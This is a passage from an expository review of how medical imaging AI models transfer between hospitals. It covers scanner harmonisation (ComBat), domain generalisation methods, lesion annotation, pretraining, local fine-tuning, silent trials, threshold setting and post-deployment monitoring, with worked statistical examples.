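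The Spanish test set was unusually hard because 76 of its 426 X-rays from patients with a positive COVID-19 test showed no sign of the disease. A network that ranked all the visible cases perfectly and guessed on those 76 would have an AUC of only 0.91. The test set's creators had also chosen the images by hand and cropped them in advance. The poor result therefore shows that training on X-rays from many hospitals in one country didn't prepare the networks for this collection, but it doesn't show how well they would do with ordinary patients in Granada.

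Standard image acquisition is the second explanation. Breast screening programmes take the same few views of every woman. The Thai researchers accepted only well-positioned, well-exposed, back-to-front X-rays of adults, and excluded portable X-rays. These rules remove much of the variation that harms other models, but they also remove many of the sickest patients, who can't stand for an X-ray. Ultrasound is much less standardised, because the image depends on how the operator holds the probe. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) found that a model with high accuracy at one site did far worse on clips from several other sources. Most of the gap remained when the test was restricted to the same shape of probe.

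The third is a sign of disease that looks much the same everywhere, together with a diagnosis that doesn't depend on local habits. A breast or prostate cancer confirmed by biopsy is a cancer in any hospital, whereas a finding of "consolidation" may depend on who writes the report. Shim and Baek's model receives only the volumes of brain regions, not the pixels, so differences in image brightness can affect it only if they cause the software that outlines the regions to make errors.

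These explanations come from comparing a few successes with a few failures. The successes share several of these properties, and no study here varied the properties one at a time for the same disease. Suleman and colleagues based their impression about multicentre training on six studies, and Yu and colleagues found no characteristic that predicted the fall in accuracy among 86 networks.

### Whether a change in learned regions predicts a loss of accuracy

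Very few studies measure both which regions a network relies on in different cohorts and how well its accuracy transfers between them. Systematic reviews compare accuracy but don't record which regions the models used, and most studies of regions use only one cohort. If networks that rely on different regions in different cohorts also transferred worse, a hospital could use a map of important regions as an early warning of poor transfer.

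Chapagai and colleagues measured both for the same network at three sites. They drew a heatmap for each finding the network flagged and calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

Enrichment is 1 when a heatmap is spread evenly over the image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heatmap, enrichment is 1.6, close to the value the researchers found. They also checked how often the heatmap's brightest point lay inside the area radiologists marked.

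| | ChestX-ray14 (internal) | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AUC from the internal test, same findings | | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Findings with less enrichment than in the internal test | | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Brightest point inside the marked area | 49% | 54% | 33% |

The network's heatmaps moved away from the chest for several findings at both external sites, but its AUC fell at one and rose at the other. Its AUC was highest in Hanoi, where the heatmaps' brightest points matched the radiologists' marks least often. The three sites differed in their findings and in how radiologists marked them, and the Hanoi labels were cleaner, so the apparent gain in Hanoi doesn't establish that heatmaps and accuracy are unrelated.

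Heatmaps were no better at identifying individual errors. Enrichment had an AUC of 0.48 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.62 in Hanoi for separating correct flags from false alarms. The network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the threshold, did better, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.69. Adding enrichment to a rule based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made the rule slightly worse, because more concentrated heatmaps went with wrong answers in the internal data and with right answers in Hanoi.

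There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from this type of heatmap. The network divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid and averages the evidence over the squares to get its score. If M is the evidence for a disease in one square, z is the score and b is a constant, then

sum of M over all squares = 100 × (z − b)

The heatmap therefore divides the model's score among the parts of the image. When a model gives a confident false positive on a chest X-ray, the evidence for it usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct answer.

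Other experiments also cast doubt on the link between a change in the features a model uses and a loss of accuracy. The breast-mass model that Moffett and colleagues tested at Emory lost accuracy even though it still focused on the mass. Tinauer and colleagues found that two kinds of Alzheimer's network had about the same accuracy but very different heatmaps. Song and colleagues found both a change in the important features and a loss of accuracy, but their kidney-injury model used hospital records, not images.

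None of these studies used the design needed to answer the question for images. Researchers would need many pairs of hospitals. For each pair, they would train several networks on each hospital's patients, then measure how much the important regions differ beyond the variation between training runs and how much accuracy the networks lose at the other hospital. If the true correlation between these two measures were 0.3, they would need about 85 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, and about 29 pairs if it were 0.5. The four large public chest X-ray collections provide only 12 combinations of training and test hospital, and these aren't independent because each collection appears in six of them.

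## Ways of making a model less dependent on one hospital

Developers can't yet tell from a model's heatmaps whether it will stay accurate at other hospitals, but they can train it to depend less on one hospital by changing the training data, the measurements, the training procedure, the labels or the network's starting weights. Because hospitals differ in both their machines and their patients, all of these methods risk hiding real signs of disease along with the differences between machines.

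### Pooling hospitals with equal prevalence

The simplest method is to train on patients from several hospitals. Ideally the disease is equally common at all of them, as in the balanced cohort of Zech and colleagues, so that recognising the hospital doesn't help the model predict the diagnosis.

Developers who don't want to discard patients to equalise prevalence can weight each training image instead, much as Wang and colleagues weighted their test images, but with the hospital in place of the patient's prior risk:

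w = P(Y) / P(Y|hospital)

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 patients, of whom 40% are ill at A and 10% at B:

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| A, healthy | 600 | 1.25 | 750 |
| B, ill | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| B, healthy | 900 | 0.83 | 750 |

After weighting, the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis in the training data. The network's probabilities are then calibrated to a prevalence of 25%, so each hospital has to adjust them to its own prevalence. Weighting can't help if one hospital supplied only sick patients, and the network can still use shortcuts found at every hospital, such as chest drains.

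Adding training data from another source doesn't always improve a model. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a CheXNet-style network on 28,673 radiologist-labelled X-rays to detect nine conditions. When they added 179,919 X-rays from CheXpert, the AUC on unseen patients from the original source fell for four conditions and didn't change significantly for the other five. On PadChest, an external test set, it rose by 0.01 to 0.04 for three conditions and fell for three others, including a drop from 0.66 to 0.55 for nodules.

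Luo and colleagues suggest that CheXpert dominated the training, since it was six times larger, had older patients and used labels that software had extracted from reports. The labels may matter most, because CheXpert has no separate label for any of the four conditions whose detection got worse on internal tests, which were masses, nodules, tuberculosis and calcification of the aorta.

### Removing scanner effects from measurements

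Harmonisation tries to remove the traces that scanners leave in pooled data. Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*, review the main methods for brain scans. The most common is ComBat, which came from gene research and works on tables of measurements, such as the thickness of each area of the cortex. It describes each measurement y as

y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the average for that brain region across all sites, and Xβ is the effect of characteristics that the researchers list, such as age and sex. The site adds γ to everyone's measurement. The remaining variation between people is ε, which the site stretches or shrinks by a factor δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and returns

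y* = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ

Suppose the expected thickness for a person's age and sex is 2.40 mm, and the scanner adds 0.20 mm and multiplies deviations from the expected thickness by 1.5. A measurement of 2.75 mm is then corrected to (2.75 − 2.40 − 0.20) / 1.5 + 2.40 = 2.50 mm.

A site with few patients gives an unreliable estimate of γ, so ComBat pulls it towards the site's average offset over all regions:

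γ* = (n τ² γ̂ + δ² γ̄) / (n τ² + δ²)

In this formula, n is the number of patients at the site, γ̂ is the offset measured for one region, γ̄ is the average offset, and τ² is the variance of the offsets between regions. If γ̂ = 0.30, γ̄ = 0.10, τ² = 0.01 and δ² = 0.04, the estimate is 0.24 with 10 patients and 0.29 with 100. The formula assumes that the scanner affects all regions in broadly similar ways. Bayer and colleagues advise against ComBat when sites differ greatly in size or when the spread of a measurement changes with age.

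Standard ComBat also assumes that age has a straight-line effect. In *Cross-site quantitative MRI harmonization*, differences between sites explained an average of 11% of the variance in a tissue measurement called R1. Standard ComBat only reduced this to 7%, while two versions that allow curved age effects reduced it to less than 1%.

One way to check harmonisation is to train a classifier to guess the site from the harmonised measurements. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, did this with healthy people from 36 sites and found that ComBat removed or reduced the site effect. They also simulated the common mistake of harmonising all the data before dividing them into training and test sets. With three sites of 25 people each, the classifier identified the site 33% of the time in people left out of the harmonisation,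 as expected from guessing, but only 25% of the time when the researchers harmonised everyone first.

A score below chance is a sign of leakage. This probably happens because ComBat gives every site the same average across training and test patients combined, so if a site's training patients lie slightly above that average, its test patients must lie slightly below it. Estimating the corrections from the training patients alone avoids this.

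ComBat adjusts each region separately and leaves the correlations between regions unchanged, although these also affect how much weight a model should give each region. CovBat, an extension, harmonises the correlations too. In simulations in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, CovBat made the site harder to detect than ComBat did, while the diagnosis was about as easy to detect with either method. Those simulations assumed that the disease changed only the average measurements. If a second disease such as heart failure makes two signs more strongly correlated at one hospital, harmonising the correlations would remove a real difference between patients.

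ComBat also needs a group of patients from every site, so a hospital can't apply it to the first patient on a new scanner. Bayer and colleagues describe Neuroharmony, which predicts the corrections from measures of image quality, such as contrast and noise. It works only if those measures fall within the range of its training data.

### When the site and the disease go together

The worst error occurs when sick patients are concentrated at some sites. Suppose the hippocampus averages 3.00 ml in healthy people and 2.40 ml in people with Alzheimer's at both of two hospitals, and their scanners are identical. At hospital A, 80% of the people scanned have Alzheimer's, and at hospital B 20% do. The overall averages are 2.52 ml at A and 2.88 ml at B. If the researchers leave the diagnosis out of X, ComBat treats this gap as a scanner effect and shifts both averages to 2.70 ml:

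| Average hippocampal volume | Before, both hospitals | After ComBat, A | After ComBat, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 3.00 ml | 3.18 ml | 2.82 ml |
| People with Alzheimer's | 2.40 ml | 2.58 ml | 2.22 ml |

In the pooled data, the difference between healthy people and patients shrinks from 0.60 to 0.38 ml. A cutoff of 2.70 ml, halfway between the original averages, would now miss more patients at A and raise more false alarms at B.

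Including the diagnosis in X largely prevents this, because ComBat then estimates γ by comparing patients with patients and healthy people with healthy people. A new patient has no diagnosis yet. If δ is 1, the formula reduces to y − γ, so only the people used to estimate γ need a diagnosis. If δ isn't 1, the result also depends on the new patient's diagnosis.

Bayer and colleagues warn that ComBat removes the effect of any characteristic that is linked to the site and missing from the list of characteristics it is told to preserve. If one clinic sees more patients with the hippocampal-sparing form of Alzheimer's and nobody has recorded which patients have it, ComBat will treat part of its effect as a property of the scanner. Successful tests of ComBat don't rule this out if the groups they compared were spread similarly across sites. *Increased power by harmonizing structural MRI site differences*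 reports that this was roughly true of its participants with schizophrenia and its controls.

### Training for features that work at every site

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average loss over all the training images. Domain adaptation also makes the network's features similar at the old and new hospitals. *PANDA* (2026) points out that this method needs scans from the new hospital during training and doesn't naturally extend to scanners that appear later. Domain generalisation aims for features that will work at hospitals the developers have never seen.

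One approach imitates the variety of scanners. MixStyle takes the output of a middle layer of the network and gives each patient's features a brightness and contrast partway towards another patient's:

x′ = [(x − μ) / σ] × σ(mix) + μ(mix)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one patient's features, and the mixed values are weighted averages of these and the other patient's. For example, if the first patient has μ = 10 and σ = 2, the other has μ = 14 and σ = 4, and the first gets 75% of the weight, the mixed mean is 11 and the mixed standard deviation is 2.5. A feature value of 12 then becomes 11 + 2.5 × (12 − 10)/2 = 13.5. The pattern stays the same but its level changes, so the network learns to rely less on the level.

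*Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (Batool, Lteif and colleagues, 2026) extends MixStyle to the asymmetry of feature values and the weight of their tails. Batool and colleagues trained on 4,647 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), an American collection, and tested on 3,126 from three other cohorts. Their method scored on average 2.4 points higher than ordinary training in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to each diagnosis. They note that MixStyle's random changes can distort features that matter for the disease. This could happen if a disease changes the overall level of a feature, as fluid does in the lungs.

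Lteif, Sreerama and colleagues (2024), in *Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, instead steered the network towards particular brain regions. They first trained an ordinary network on NACC and averaged its Shapley-value maps for each diagnosis. They then trained a second network with an extra term in its loss that penalised attention far from those maps. It had to distinguish healthy people, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses, with a rule that calls everyone healthy added for comparison:

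| Method | NACC (internal) | ADNI | AIBL | Framingham | External average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3 | 42.7 | 66.1 | 48.1 | 52.3 |
| RSC | 55.5 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| Mixup | 62.8 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 34.3 | 47.7 |
| Guided attention | 66.5 | 42.9 | 73.4 | 49.1 | 55.1 |
| Call everyone healthy | 54.3 | 26.4 | 72.6 | 69.7 | 56.3 |

RSC hides the features the network uses most, to make it learn others. Mixup blends pairs of scans and their labels. Both did worse than ordinary training. RSC may have done worse because the features it hid were the real signs of Alzheimer's.

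The gain from guided attention looks less impressive beside the last row, since 73% of the people in AIBL were healthy. Macro-F1, a fairer measure, rose from 46 to 48 on the external cohorts, compared with about 23 for calling everyone healthy. The second network also inherits the first one's mistakes, because the maps come from the first network, not from anatomy. The guided network's attention did correlate better with the damage found in the brains of 23 people who had died within a year of their scan, but this is a small sample.

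A newer model, *LoV3D* (2026), reached 82.9% on AIBL without adjustment to that cohort. Its average over the three diagnoses was 74.2%, compared with the 33% that calling everyone healthy would score. The two studies used different selections of scans, so the gap between their results is only approximate.

Simple methods can do as well as specialised ones. Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, used to test classifiers that detect the spread of breast cancer. In *MorphGen* (2025), networks trained at one hospital scored 62.4 on average with ordinary training and 62.3 with RSC, a specialised method. Ordinary training scored 85.5 with augmentation, which means showing the network randomly altered copies of each image. In *PhaseAT* (2026), a separate comparison on Camelyon17, accuracy was 77.9% for ordinary training, about 81–82% for recent generalisation methods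 and 85.7% for the paper's new method. Those gains are smaller than the gain from augmentation in *MorphGen*, so new methods should be compared with a well-augmented baseline, as in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), which applies the same strong augmentation to every method it tests.

Disentanglement aims to sort features instead of suppressing them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, convert each image into 64 numbers and pass these to three small networks. The first learns to predict the diagnosis, the second learns to produce similar outputs for people who have the same site or sex or a similar age, and the third captures the remaining differences between individuals. A decoder is trained to rebuild the input from all three outputs, which discourages loss of information.

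For distinguishing mild cognitive impairment from healthy ageing in ADNI, the method was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the best rival. That difference is small, given that results varied by about four points between the five test groups. Those groups came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform at a new hospital. The loss also has no term that keeps site information out of the disease part. If a scanner trace predicts the diagnosis, using it in that part will lower the loss, as it would in an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate characteristics that nobody recorded.

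### What it costs to ignore differences between hospitals

Many of these methods push the network towards features that have the same distribution at every hospital. This is harmful if the patients really differ. Suppose that 50% of patients at a specialist clinic and 10% at a general hospital have the disease. If the features have the same distribution at both, the network will flag the same share of patients at both, say 30%. It must then miss the disease in at least 20 of every 100 patients at the clinic and raise at least 20 false alarms per 100 patients at the general hospital. Flagging a different share changes how the errors are split between the two, but the figures still add up to at least 40 because prevalence differs by 40 percentage points.

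Matching the features only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem, but not the one caused by different forms of a disease. In the earlier example of two Alzheimer's clinics, the same scan corresponded to a different probability of disease at each, so a model that gives that scan the same probability at both clinics is wrong for at least one.

*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) mathematically compares ordinary training with a causal model, which uses only the variables that influence the outcome. The causal model has the smallest worst-case error when those variables can change by any amount. Ordinary training can do better when the changes are moderate, and it is more robust when an unmeasured influence on the outcome changes.

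Their own method covers the range between the two. It minimises

average loss + λ × variance between hospitals of the loss gradient

The gradient measures how much the loss at each hospital would change if the model's weights changed slightly. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a large λ moves the model towards the causal one. The best λ depends on how the next hospital will differ, which developers rarely know in advance.

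A model that uses only the causes of a disease isn't a good ideal for most diagnostic imaging, however. A model for Alzheimer's would have to ignore shrinkage of the hippocampus, because that is a consequence of the disease. A more useful goal is a model that relies on signs the disease produces in the same way everywhere.

### Marking the lesion

Developers can also train a network using the location of disease in each image. Luo and colleagues had radiologists draw a box around every abnormality in their training X-rays. They trained one network, CheXNet, with only a yes or no label for each condition, and a second, CheXDet, with the boxes. CheXDet proposes suspicious areas and gives each a probability, and the highest becomes the probability for the whole image.

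With at least 40% of the training data, the two had similar AUCs in the internal test. They differed in the external ones:

| Condition | External test | CheXNet | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | NIH | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Fracture | PadChest | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | PadChest | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mass | PadChest | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | PadChest | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Pleural effusion | PadChest | 0.95 | 0.94 |

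Training with boxes drawn around abnormalities helped most when the abnormalities were small and could appear almost anywhere. For these conditions, CheXDet, which was trained with boxes, did better on external data with only 20% of the training data than CheXNet did with all of it. CheXNet's AUC for fractures was 0.93 internally, but it did no better than guessing on the NIH patients. In PadChest, the two networks did not differ significantly on five of the nine conditions, including effusion.

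The boxes may not explain all of CheXDet's advantage, because it also used a different network design and larger images (768 pixels across instead of 512), which should help to find fractures and nodules. Drawing boxes takes radiologists a lot of time. Luo and colleagues believe that CheXDet still learned some shortcuts, because it too lost accuracy on external data. Boxes could also discourage a network from using legitimate context, such as an enlarged heart that explains a shadow in the lung.

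### Starting from related images

Pretraining means training a network on a large collection of images, then adapting it to the task. Many teams start with ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. One COVID-19 study tested whether pretraining on chest X-rays works better. Its training collection had 184 COVID-19 images from publications, websites and users' submissions, and 5,000 images without COVID-19 from Stanford, so a network could get the diagnosis right just by recognising the source.

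A network designed for COVID-19 was perfect in the internal test but had little or no ability to detect the disease in the external tests. A network pretrained on chest X-rays had an AUC of only 0.63 internally but did better in all three external tests. Another pretrained network had the best external results overall, though it had already been trained on more than 3,000 COVID-19 images from a private hospital collection.

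The researchers then covered the lungs with a black box. The networks that weren't pretrained on chest X-rays still had AUCs of about 0.8 or more, so they were getting most of their information from outside the lungs. The AUCs of the pretrained networks fell to within 0.15 of random guessing (0.5), which suggests that they relied more on the lungs. But the box may also have covered some shortcuts, and a weak network has less accuracy to lose. Consistent performance across hospitals isn't enough either, since random guessing has the same AUC everywhere.

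Pretraining can help even if the images show another part of the body. Lteif and colleagues started some of their brain-imaging networks from weights that other researchers had trained on chest CT scans. This raised macro-F1 on external data from 42 to 46 for ordinary training and from 40 to 48 for guided attention. Guided attention did better than ordinary training only with pretraining, so the starting weights mattered more than the generalisation method.

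### Fine-tuning on local patients

A hospital can also continue training an existing model on its own patients, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it learned. Hospitals then no longer share a single model, but each model's weights can fit the local scanner and patients. The benefit can be large, as it was when Song and colleagues refitted their kidney-injury model and when developers retrained the first stage of the retinal model that Lasko and colleagues describe.

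Fine-tuning can teach a model new shortcuts. A model fine-tuned at Mount Sinai could learn to recognise the X-ray machines used on the wards and treat them as a sign of pneumonia, which was more common there. This could happen even if its original developers had removed every trace of their own hospitals. The shortcut would improve the model's results on other Mount Sinai patients, but comparing patients from the same department and machine would reveal it.

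Some local shortcuts arise by chance. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 400 scans, 20 of which show the disease. A meaningless feature that appears in half of all scans has a 2% chance of appearing in at least 15 of those 20, so about 20 of every 1,000 such features would look like signs of the disease. Retraining only the last layer leaves fewer weights to fit such coincidences, and it worked better than retraining the whole network in Jabbour and colleagues' heart-failure experiment. But the last layer can only combine features that the network already detects. If a new scanner blurs the edge of the hippocampus, the earlier layers may need to change, as the first stage of the retinal model did.

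## Checking a model before and after it moves

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it can measure how well the model works on its own patients before doctors rely on it. The hospital compares its patients, scanners and labels with those of the training cohort, then runs the model on local scans without showing doctors the results. It keeps checking for as long as the model is in use.

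### Comparing patients, scanners and labels

The hospital first needs a description of the training cohort, including the patients' ages, the severity and prevalence of the disease, the makes of scanner and the source of the labels. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, wants suppliers to disclose this in something like a nutrition label, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also advises buyers to ask which other hospitals use the device and whether their patients and staffing are similar. ECRI is developing a way to track AI devices for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US.

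Image files carry headers that should describe how staff took each scan, but these are often incomplete. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found that one header field gave the direction of the view in only 56.5% of 22,274 X-rays, and that 2.9% of those entries would have caused a side view to be treated as a frontal one. Someone therefore has to look at a sample of the images as well.

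The hospital should also settle its definition of the disease before the trial. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a drop in accuracy means the model is failing or the cases were labeled differently. Lasko and colleagues describe a model from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its accuracy dropped in an outside study at least partly because the researchers defined sepsis more carefully.

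### The silent trial

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, recommend testing the model on the hospital's past scans and then running it in silent mode. The model processes each new scan and the hospital records the output, but doctors don't see it, so it can't influence the diagnoses. Silent mode also tests the model on the blurred and badly positioned images that a curated test set may leave out.

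The hospital then calculates sensitivity, specificity and calibration for all patients, and separately by scanner, department, age, sex and severity. It should also compare patients who already have a treatment device, such as a chest drain, with those who don't. Where possible, the diagnosis used to check the model should come from a biopsy, a CT scan or later follow-up, because a radiologist's report may miss the same cases as the model.

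A simple check of calibration is to divide the number of sick patients by the sum of the predicted probabilities. If the probabilities for 10,000 scans add up to 150 and 100 patients are sick, the ratio is 0.67, so the model overestimates risk by 50%. With 100 sick patients, chance alone can move the ratio by about 20% in either direction.

Calibration usually suffers more than ranking when a model moves, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). One of its examples is a model that predicts death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The results implied that in a new cohort the model's AUC would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, and its ratio of observed to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89. At the extremes of that ratio, the model would predict about four times as many deaths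 as occurred, or about half as many.

Silent mode can't show what doctors will do with the output. Youssef and colleagues point out that different teams act differently on the same recommendation. Schabacker notes that a quick glance is enough to satisfy a rule requiring a doctor to check the AI's reading of an X-ray, and that the hospital doesn't learn how often the doctor catches a serious error unless it audits those checks.

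### How many scans the trial needs

Sick patients are usually the scarce ones. If the model detects 90 of 100 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. The number of scans it takes to find those 100 patients depends on prevalence:

| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Scans needed to find 100 sick patients | 10,000 | 333 |
| Healthy patients among them | 9,900 | 233 |
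| 95% interval for a specificity measured at 90% | 89–91% | 85–93% |

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a model takes at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two groups, those with the disease and those without it. Checking subgroups takes far more scans, because a trial with 100 sick patients may include only 20 with a rarer form of the disease.

Rereading only some of the scans saves work but can leave a hospital with a very imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and flags 1,080 of the 10,000 scans in the first column. Radiologists reread all of these, plus a random 1,000 of the 8,920 it did not flag, which saves about 80% of the reading. Those 8,920 include ten missed patients, so the sample should contain about one, and each one the radiologists find stands for about nine. The estimated sensitivity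 is 100% if they find none, 91% if they find one and 77% if they find three, and all of these results could easily occur.

Searching the hospital's records for past confirmed cases is quicker, but it tends to collect clear cases, which inflate the results.

### Setting the threshold

If the model ranks local patients well but flags too many or too few, the hospital may only need a new threshold. If the predicted probabilities are wrong only because prevalence differs, the hospital can correct them without new diagnoses by multiplying the predicted odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. Otherwise, it has to choose the threshold from its own results.

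Suppose a hospital wants the model to detect at least 90% of sick patients and has 100 sick patients to test it on. If it sets the threshold so that the model detects 90 of them, the true sensitivity has roughly an even chance of being below 90%, because a different 100 patients would have given a different threshold. To be 95% sure of reaching 90%, the hospital must set the threshold low enough to detect 96 of the 100.

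That caution causes more false alarms. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and sick patients score 2 points higher on average, a threshold with 90% sensitivity gives false alarms for 24% of healthy patients, and one with 96% sensitivity gives them for 40%. A larger trial would let the hospital set the threshold closer to its real target.

The hospital should then measure performance on scans that it didn't use to choose the threshold. If it wants a separate threshold for each make of scanner, it needs enough sick patients scanned on each make.

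### Finding out why accuracy fell

Suppose the developer reported a sensitivity of 90%, but the model detects only 75 of the hospital's 100 sick patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 82%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital can start with the easiest checks, which are having radiologists reread the missed cases to rule out wrong labels and comparing results across scanners and departments. It can then check whether the AUC has fallen by more than the hospital's case mix explains.

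If these checks leave part of the fall in performance unexplained, the next step is to test which regions the model uses. Dai and colleagues masked a region and retrained the model, which requires the developer's help. A hospital that can only run the model can alter images and record how the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the metal letters between X-rays. It can also pair sick and healthy patients from the same department and scanner and check whether the AUC drops. The holdout randomization test also needs no retraining.

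Ideally the developer would run the same tests on its own patients. If the output depends heavily on corner marks at both hospitals, the model has a fault that a new threshold can't repair. If the model relies on the hippocampus and the new hospital sees many patients with the hippocampal-sparing form of Alzheimer's, the model may have been right for its original patients, and fine-tuning on local patients is a reasonable response. The region tests can help choose a remedy, but the decision to use the model should rest on its measured accuracy, since a model can rely on the right region and still be wrong.

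### Whether an outside test is enough

Many medical journals expect developers to test a model on patients from outside hospitals, with good reason. External tests revealed that some COVID-19 networks had learned to recognise where an image came from. They also spare hospitals from repeating failed trials, since a model that has done badly at three outside hospitals is a poor candidate for a fourth.

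Critics of this approach argue that a good external result does not justify using a model everywhere. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a large hospital that builds a model to predict who will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well there but poorly at a small rural hospital that adopts it. The large hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use, and the rural one does not. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the first hospital to stop using the model, and they argue that the demand for models that work everywhere often produces ones that are mediocre at many sites.

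Youssef and colleagues go further and would replace external validation with tests at each hospital, before use and regularly afterwards. They argue that patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in all three, we would have to ask how.

Van Calster and colleagues say that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements vary and change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUC at the cancer centres. Van Calster and colleagues still want more external tests, and say that good results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring. They question journals' requirement for external tests because it may encourage developers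 to report the one outside hospital where their model did well.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far a model's inputs reflect local care. The main examples from Futoma and Youssef use hospital records, in which treatments and test orders are inputs. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also uses such records. In this intensive-care study, simpler models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere. Scans contain less information about local care, and Futoma and colleagues accept that broad transfer may be feasible in some imaging, such as detecting diabetic eye disease. But scans still contain traces of the ward, the machine and the treatment, so the critics' argument also applies to images, though less strongly.

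But Youssef and colleagues are too optimistic about how reliable a local test is. If a model's true sensitivity at a hospital is 80%, a local test with 100 sick patients has about a 13% chance of showing 85% or more. With 25 sick patients, the chance is about 23%. External tests are good at eliminating bad models, and hospitals need local tests to decide whether and how to use the rest.

### Hospitals with too few patients

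A small hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year will see about 50 patients with a disease with a prevalence of 1%. Finding 100 would take two years, during which its scanner or the model's software might change. It may also have no staff who can run the analysis. If regulators made every hospital run a full trial, small ones might have to do without AI that would help their patients.

Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, are concerned that models may worsen existing health inequalities because regions with little data are so often missing from training collections. These regions most need local tests but are least able to run them.

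One reply is that similar hospitals can pool their trials. Another is that a small hospital can combine a small local test with existing external results:

combined estimate = external average + w × (local result − external average)

w = variance between hospitals / (variance between hospitals + variance of the local result)

Suppose that tests at many other hospitals found an average sensitivity of 88%, and that the true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The new hospital measures 75%:

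| Local trial | Weight on the local result | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 sick patients detected | 23% | 85% |
| 150 of 200 sick patients detected | 75% | 78% |

A disappointing result from 20 local patients is mostly noise, so the external evidence should dominate, but a local result from 200 patients should count for more. The method assumes that the new hospital is broadly like those already tested, so it would mislead a hospital with a make of scanner that none of the others had. It also needs external tests at many hospitals, which most models lack.

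### Monitoring after launch

Lasko and colleagues define a site as a place at a particular time, so a hospital can become a new site without moving. Van Calster and colleagues describe what this did to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery from clinical information. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the figures changed as follows:

| | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
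|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the growing error.

The share of scans that the model flags is the easiest quantity to monitor, because it requires no diagnoses. Monitoring it would quickly reveal a change like the one Blum and colleagues measured between mammography machines. If a clinic that scans 200 women a week replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one, the number of flagged scans would fall from about 47 a week to 10.

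The flag rate is much worse at revealing missed disease. Suppose the model has a specificity of 90% and the prevalence is 1%. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the share of scans the model flags drops only from 10.8% to 10.5%. In a hospital with 200 scans a week, that is a difference of less than one flag a week. The hospital would need confirmed diagnoses to notice the change, and collecting 100 patients with the disease would take about a year.

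Those diagnoses also become less reliable after launch. A radiologist who has seen the model's flag is more likely to report the finding, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The hospital can avoid this by hiding the output for a random sample of scans until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. It should also keep a fixed set of local scans with confirmed diagnoses and test every software update on them before using it.

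Automated quality control can help detect changes in the images themselves. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a free set of tools for chest X-rays, using data from 39 centres in seven countries. It standardises brightness, crops borders, removes text and marks poor images for review. In tests on outside data, it removed all the text from 88.5% of X-rays, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5%, it painted over part of the lungs after mistaking jewellery or metal on clothing for text.

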